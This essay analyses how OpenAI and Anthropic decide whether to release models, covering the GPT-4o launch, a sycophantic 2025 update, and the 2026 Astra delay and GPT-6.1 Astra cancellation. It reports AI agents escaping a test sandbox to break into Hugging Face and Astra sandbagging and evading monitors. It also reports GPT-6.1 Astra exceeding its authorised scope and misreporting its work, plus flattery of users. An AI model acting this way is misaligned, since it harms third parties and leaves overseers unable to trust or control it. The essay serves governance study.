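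OpenAI's leaders had scheduled the launch for May. In April the team member, who spoke anonymously, warned Murati and others that the schedule would be tight. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed its procedures and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

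The team then completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. One of the Post's sources said the company had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

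OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and committed to allow more time in future. The team member said the week had been enough but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

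Some of the safety work took place outside that single week. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before release, according to OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They could find many problems early, but the versions they saw were at different stages of training and had different safeguards, so somebody still had to test the final model for the severe risks listed in the framework.

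The fallback plan was better than one would guess from the party invitations. It let a reviewer stop the new version without cancelling the launch, so a refusal was much less disruptive for everyone. In the Challenger case, by contrast, the engineers' only remedy was to delay the flight. But the plan could work only if the tests revealed a problem within the week.

The tests were so short because of the deadline, and the deadline did not move because the people who set it could also decide that the testing was adequate. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in June 2024 that the teams applying the framework might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time. A rule requiring a fixed number of days for testing after engineers finish the model would have addressed this directly, even without giving anyone a new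 veto.

There is no good evidence that a longer test would have changed the decision. OpenAI's system card, published in August 2024, rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release, and no later evidence has shown that the model crossed a higher threshold. OpenAI may have judged the risks the framework covers correctly despite the rushed procedure, but the same procedure would have been a poor way to examine a model that staff expected to fail.

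OpenAI did delay part of the release. Held said the company had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI then planned to give a small group of users its new voice feature in late June, but postponed this by a month. It said it needed to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its computers for millions of users. Because the delay changed an existing plan and had a stated safety reason, it may be a case of a safety check delaying a release, but the other two reasons make it weak evidence.

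Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on the long-term control of AI, resigned within days of the launch, and their resignations drew more attention than the tests. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He criticised the company's priorities in general and didn't mention a specific unsafe release.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, which may have delayed such public criticism. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned; Kokotajlo's were worth about $1.7 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI dropped it. In June Kokotajlo, Hilton and other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking companies to protect staff who raise concerns about risk, including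 those who go public after internal channels fail.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that such a right could backfire, because product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to block a launch or criticise it publicly later. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival lab, replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam's warning is more convincing about public criticism than about vetoes, because if a launch needs a reviewer's approval, the product team can't avoid the reviewer by leaving them out of a meeting.

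### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o's clearest problem appeared a year after its release, and the framework did not measure it. OpenAI regularly retrained the model to adjust its personality and make it more helpful, and in April 2025 one of these updates made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, shows unusually clearly how the company made a routine release decision.

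The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings probably made the problem worse.

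Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and the results looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm, although staff also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to some users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those who tried it seemed to like it.

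Experts inside OpenAI also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process did not include a test for it.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a few experts' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Similarly, the night before the Challenger launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly thought cold O-rings were dangerous but could not quantify the danger from the available data, and the launch went ahead. OpenAI's testers had much vaguer doubts than Boisjoly, though, and the danger was far less immediate.

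The A/B test was worse than uninformative about sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery may be more likely to approve a bad update than a good one. Sah and Stiglitz assume the reverse about reviewers. Suppose a sycophantic update passes the A/B test nine times in ten, and a sound one seven times in ten. A pass then raises the odds that the update is sycophantic by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. OpenAI had also relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it, so the test was prone to miss a problem that the training had helped to create.

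The launch began on Thursday 24 April, and by Friday the update had reached all users. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been public for roughly five days. The recovery was quick, but the checks before release had already failed to stop the update, and OpenAI could restore the old version for users only because the model ran on its own computers.

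The best explanation for this failure is the lack of a reliable test for sycophancy. With one, the testers would have had a number to set against the A/B results, and the same decision-makers might well have waited. The post-mortem gives no sign of a deadline that forced the launch. Decision structure contributed because the experts could express doubts but not block the release, and because the decision-makers used good user metrics to settle the disagreement. If the testers had held a veto, they might have stopped the update, but they would have had to act on a vague feeling, and a lab that stops every update that feels slightly off would stop many harmless ones.

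In response, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, invite some users to try updates early and announce even subtle changes, since it had released this update without notice.

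The new rule on testers' impressions matters most, because testers' doubts can now be enough to hold back an update even when the metrics are favourable. But the post-mortem does not identify who approved the April launch, or who would decide whether a tester's doubt was serious enough to block a future one.

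## OpenAI, 2026: Astra delayed and GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on releasing a major new model. In 2026 the company delayed one such model, Astra, on safety grounds and withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These are the clearest known cases of OpenAI holding back a model, and both came after its AI agents had attacked another company.

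### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company rewrote that April, sets rules for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

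Staff test each covered model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate can approve or reject this advice, and accepts any remaining risk.

The chief executive appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. An appendix adds that the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can go ahead with a release even if the members haven't agreed.

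The rewrite did settle who decides whether a model needs a review, the point on which Murati had doubted Altman's word. When the need is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so it would be hard for a chief executive to override the group without staff finding out.

The board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. The committee's authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions. One was that the committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, could require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model was within the company's own risk thresholds.

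This gives OpenAI a second body that can stop a release on its own. But like the board's right of reversal, this power works only if the committee uses it in time. None of the four posts OpenAI published about Astra's safety in August and early September 2026 mentions the committee.

### If a rival releases first

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements for a kind of ability if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are.

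A sensible argument for this is that if anyone can already download a model that helps with hacking, a strict filter on ChatGPT protects few people and mostly inconveniences honest users. But OpenAI would judge for itself how much risk it was adding, while losing customers to a less careful competitor. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than that competitor is also weaker than it looks, because if several labs made it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab. The unilateralist's curse would then affect safeguards as well as releases. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra.

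### A second framework, with legal force

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes a model evading the people who run it. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI must not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk enough. A deliberate breach could make OpenAI legally liable under SB 53.

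But the legal duty does little to spread the decision among more people. The new framework refers to the 2025 appendix for details of who approves a deployment, so the chief executive or his delegate still judges whether a risk is acceptable. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight rather than approval. OpenAI also describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as exploratory, and these are the thresholds closest to the faults its staff later found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

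### The Preparedness team

Just before OpenAI had to apply its rules to a Critical model, it reorganised the people who ran the tests. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. It said its leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

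Both sides describe roughly the same arrangement and disagree mostly about whether to call it a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, now works on AI that improves itself. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, when OpenAI merged safety work back into research.

TNW saw arguments for and against the change. No single team now has a complete view, but specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner than a central office would, and may be harder to ignore. Boeing's MCAS is a reason for doubt, because engineers close to the design noticed its weakness and Boeing still went ahead with it. At OpenAI, much depends on whether Jain hears such concerns and what she can do about them.

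OpenAI still recognised a dangerous model about a week after the reorganisation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the old team had probably designed many of the tests.

### Astra, from 6 August to 3 September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was one of at least three such escapes in three weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next.

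Astra had no part in the attack. But on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, staff concluded they could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

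The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still describing the revision as a future task.

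OpenAI could answer that Critical was only a possibility on 7 August, and that the new controls were the missing standard. The first answer is weak, because the company says elsewhere that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The second is better, but a company that writes the standard while holding back a finished model has an incentive to write one that the model can meet.

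OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff from safety, security and research. If those staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's rules did for Starliner's return, but OpenAI's release rules contain no equivalent.

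OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

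The gate held by the definition used for these cases, though only for a few weeks, because the finding came first and both OpenAI and the White House official described a delay to existing plans. OpenAI also narrowed the release, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work, with a programme for cyber-defenders to follow. Altman apologised to users frustrated by the staggered launch, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the four weeks between the finding and the release was delay.

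It is equally hard to tell what OpenAI achieved in those weeks. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But some of that improvement came from long-running work on alignment and training. Comparing Astra on 6 August with Astra on 3 September would be better, but OpenAI's posts don't give that comparison.

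OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over the written reasoning that monitors read and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI noted that its evidence came largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, objected that Astra was unusually aware of being tested and might have behaved well to pass.

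On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results that gave the critics some support. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks, including posting from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's tests had indicated the opposite. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so neither set of tests establishes how it would behave in real use. But the institute used different tests and found a problem that OpenAI's reviewers had not.

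### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In the week before 28 September, it announced another temporary halt, this time to training its top models on tasks that use external tools. By then another OpenAI model had gained access to a database in Australia's health system. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release, and the company confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

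*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the Journal's report. Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the report did not identify. It fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on reporting its work back to them, and it did not always describe that work accurately. According to other reports, it also sometimes exceeded its task without asking and tried to use external tools unsafely. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

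Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has not publicly identified who made the decision. Under its rules, that would be Altman or his delegate. Jain could have been the delegate and explained the decision to the press, but that is weak evidence that Jain made it. The public accounts also leave out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether any executive wanted to proceed, and whether the board's committee took part.

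These omissions make it hard to tell who really decides. If Altman wanted to release the model and gave way to Jain, OpenAI's safety staff have more power than its rules give them. If everyone agreed as soon as they saw the results, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

GPT-6.1 Astra still fits the definition of a gate holding better than any other OpenAI release. OpenAI had planned a month for the release and cancelled it after a specific finding. Poor performance probably doesn't explain the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which also draws on the Journal, that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

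The decision also matches OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic update of 2025, to treat deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. Neither is among the three kinds of ability for which the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds. Under the framework, they matter mainly when OpenAI judges whether a highly capable model could itself cause severe harm. A lab that looked only at its thresholds could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra and much the same safeguards.

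Changes to the tests may have contributed. By 22 September, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and run the new versions on GPT-6 Astra, according to the correction log for that model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). It is not known whether the updated evaluations included the two on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

### What the hold cost

OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation became public, it updated that model's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, so at least one new product didn't depend on the withheld model. OpenAI also sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices appear in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

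OpenAI said it would keep developing the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on the faults. On 17 November it released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying ChatGPT users and developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better flagship, depending on which day in October OpenAI had originally chosen. The new model was cheaper for developers and had stricter safeguards that might hinder some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

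Having a substitute made the hold easier for OpenAI, just as having a SpaceX capsule made it easier for NASA to send Starliner home empty. Frequent releases may generally help safety reviewers in this way, since skipping one version sets the company back weeks instead of a year, but they also leave less time to test each version. Even with a substitute, OpenAI lost a flagship model the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

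### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI's formal decision structure can't by itself explain the company's new caution, because the structure had changed so little. In May 2024, when OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week, the leadership made the decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and that was still the arrangement in 2026. The attorneys general had strengthened the board's committee, but there is no public sign that the committee used its power.

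The Hugging Face attack is the best candidate. OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's hacking ability as its two reasons for slowing down in August. The attack also changed what the company tested. Engineers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the attack and added traps to see whether a model would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for the traps in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none. When GPT-6.1 Astra later did badly at staying within its authorised scope, OpenAI's staff had the attack as a recent example of what that could lead to.

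This explanation is compatible with a working internal gate. The incident probably gave OpenAI better tests and more attentive decision-makers, and a test result then stopped a release. But the caution may not last once memory of the incident fades. NASA was also more careful after the Challenger disaster, but it lost Columbia 17 years later.

Political pressure probably mattered too. House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, and an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Journal published first, but OpenAI knew the story was coming because Jain had spoken to the newspaper. Political pressure better explains why a company would publicise its restraint than why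 researchers reported a problem.

The evidence that lawsuits were a cause is weaker. On 16 November, seven weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. OpenAI's lawyers could have expected such a suit and would not have wanted the company to release a model with known faults of the same kind, but no public account describes them advising against release.

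Investors could have pushed OpenAI either to release the model or to withhold it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason both to avoid another scandal and to have the best model on the market. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks it unlikely that OpenAI withheld the model to make its technology look powerful, noting signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That motive also fits poorly with the faults OpenAI described. A model that misreports its own work is harder to sell to businesses, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fix it, but the fault is a poor advertisement for its technology.

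OpenAI slowed down even though competition should have made a delay less likely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic's leaders called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the idea. The competitive pressure may have eased by then, because a company loses less by waiting if it expects its rivals to wait too.

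OpenAI's safety tests most likely stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but its leaders had unusually strong reasons to listen at the time, and no rule required them to accept the reviewers' advice. This fits the prediction that a founder-centric lab's decisions vary with what its leader currently believes.

### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it seemingly waited weeks before telling Australian officials about the health database. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, its competitors may not, and each has a financial reason to take advantage of a rival's delay. Jackson wants governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

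Several academics took a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests, but said such decisions should not depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said nobody would expect the maker to sell it. He also said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

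The developer's own restraint still matters a good deal. OpenAI's researchers found the faults before any outsider could have, and a government licensing body would probably never have seen GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company dropped it first. Official approval would be required in addition to the lab's own, so it could stop an unsafe model only when the lab wanted to release it. The FAA's record with the 737 MAX also suggests that a regulator adds little if it relies on the company to do most of the checking.

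A licence to release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing. Only someone with access to the company's internal work could have objected to how it ran that test. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessors will work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. As far as is publicly known, none of them can stop a release, but they may be able to find out who makes that decision.

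## Anthropic: two signatures, a trust and a dropped commitment to pause

Seven people, most of whom had just left OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. Under the company's written rules, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs a second official's agreement to approve a major release. On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's process, in which the chief executive can go ahead without his advisers' agreement. But Anthropic has revised its rules eight times since 2023, twice when its models were close to a limit.

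### Who signs

The rules are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework published by an AI company. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff tested a new model and wrote a report arguing either that it fell well short of the capability thresholds or that its safeguards were strong enough. The report went to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of making the policy work. These two made the "ultimate determination" and settled any questions about deployment. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, before the release.

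Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version on the company's list in early December. It keeps the two signatures, but they now apply mainly to a Risk Report that staff write every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. After colleagues criticise the draft, Amodei and the officer approve the report and any release plans that depend on it. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

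The exception concerns cases where Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but wants to proceed because other companies' models make much of that risk unavoidable. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. It seems sensible to require more approvals when the case for safety is weakest. But the officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may well decide whether the analysis played a major role, and therefore whether the extra approvals are needed. The dispute between Murati and Altman over GPT-4 Turbo was about the same kind of question.

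### Whether two signatures make two vetoes

The natural reading of the policy is that Amodei and the officer can each refuse a release, so every release needs both approvals and a disagreement blocks it. But Anthropic has not written down what happens if the two disagree. The policy also leaves out the officer's name and manager.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders, and the seven co-founders own roughly equal shares of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A co-founder who refuses to sign is therefore harder to overrule than an ordinary employee and has less to fear from the chief executive. But people who started a company together may judge a model in much the same way.

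At the illustrative rates used for Sah and Stiglitz's model, each signer would approve 0.3 of unsafe models, so 0.09 would get through if the two judged independently. If the officer gave way half the time when Amodei wanted to release a model and the officer had doubts, the share would rise to 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.20. If the two also shared a single judgement half the time, it would reach about 0.25, not far below the 0.3 that would pass with one signer.

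Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of these figures is most accurate. As far as is publicly known, neither signer has refused a release that the other wanted.

### The Trust, the board and the founders' company

The Trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety while still allowing profits for investors, according to the lawyers who drafted the Trust (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. In October the trustees added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist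 Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

The Trust receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of outside reviewers. It can directly stop a release only if the marginal risk exception applies. Otherwise it can only replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had a similar power in 2023, and they too could not use it to stop a single release without provoking a crisis.

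The Trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum writer loops (2026) listed seven seats as of October. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held two, and a director elected by investors held a third. The Trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left six directors. If they split evenly, the chief executive breaks the tie.

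A supermajority of investors could also terminate the Trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Under a new arrangement set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters just before the sale is complete, while the Trust keeps its right to elect most directors. Anthropic describes the co-founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

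In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees would have a formal role through their special class of shares.

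### How well "consensus-seeking" fits

Outsiders often think Anthropic makes decisions collectively, and parts of its procedure support that view. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and the company asks for broad internal criticism before anyone signs it. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted final version. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer if they prefer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's agreements might have done that before 2024.

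All of this lets employees express their views, but it doesn't give them a veto. Anthropic's rules give that power to two people, at least one of whom is a founder.

There is little first-hand evidence of how the company makes decisions. Askell's remark about her part in launch discussions is some evidence that informal objections influence decisions, but it is one employee's account, and she did not describe stopping a launch. The co-founders' equal ownership makes it plausible that Amodei has to persuade the other six, but it doesn't show that he does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. That is an informed outsider's opinion, and culture is weaker evidence than a dispute whose outcome is known.

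Anthropic is probably best described as a company controlled by a small group of founders who consult widely. Power is spread among seven people instead of one, as at OpenAI. This is still some way from deciding by consensus among the staff who test the models.

### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic's best-known delay came before it had a scaling policy or a trust. The company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed.

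This was real restraint, and it was probably expensive. ChatGPT became the product most people associated with AI, and Anthropic might have been first. Nobody can reliably estimate the loss, because an unknown company's chatbot might not have attracted the same attention.

The delay only loosely fits the definition of a gate holding. No launch date is publicly known, and the stated worry was about showing the world a more advanced system, not about a test that Claude had failed. The founders could also decide among themselves, and few customers were waiting. Anthropic's reason for ending the delay was an early form of the marginal risk argument, that holding Claude back protected the public less once a rival had released something comparable.

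### Claude Opus 4 and a changed footnote

By 2025 the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every Claude model until then had needed only the second level, ASL-2. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons needed ASL-3, which meant stronger barriers against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If staff could not show that a model fell well short of that threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed the threshold.

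Claude Opus 4 was the first model to reach that point. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. These included classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

There is no good public evidence that this delayed the launch. Anthropic had published plans for the classifiers and other ASL-3 measures in October 2024, seven months before the launch, so engineers had time to build them. It also restricted what users could get from Opus 4 but not who could use it. The policy worked here because it made safeguards a condition of launch well in advance, which gave staff a reason to finish them.

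Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had introduced the safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It had expected the security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, changed a footnote on insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined them as anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

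Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger from Opus 4 was that large numbers of people would get an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to cause this than a theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and Anthropic could not patch those weights as it could patch a jailbreak.

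It isn't known whether Opus 4 would have failed the older standard. If it would have, the amendment had the same effect as an override, and the timing makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Otherwise, Anthropic only clarified a rule it already met.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, if the company could not meet ASL-3 and had no equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

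In early February 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that the risk from any misaligned goals in the model was acceptable.

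Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much more demanding one, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it was no longer required to reach a satisfactory answer.

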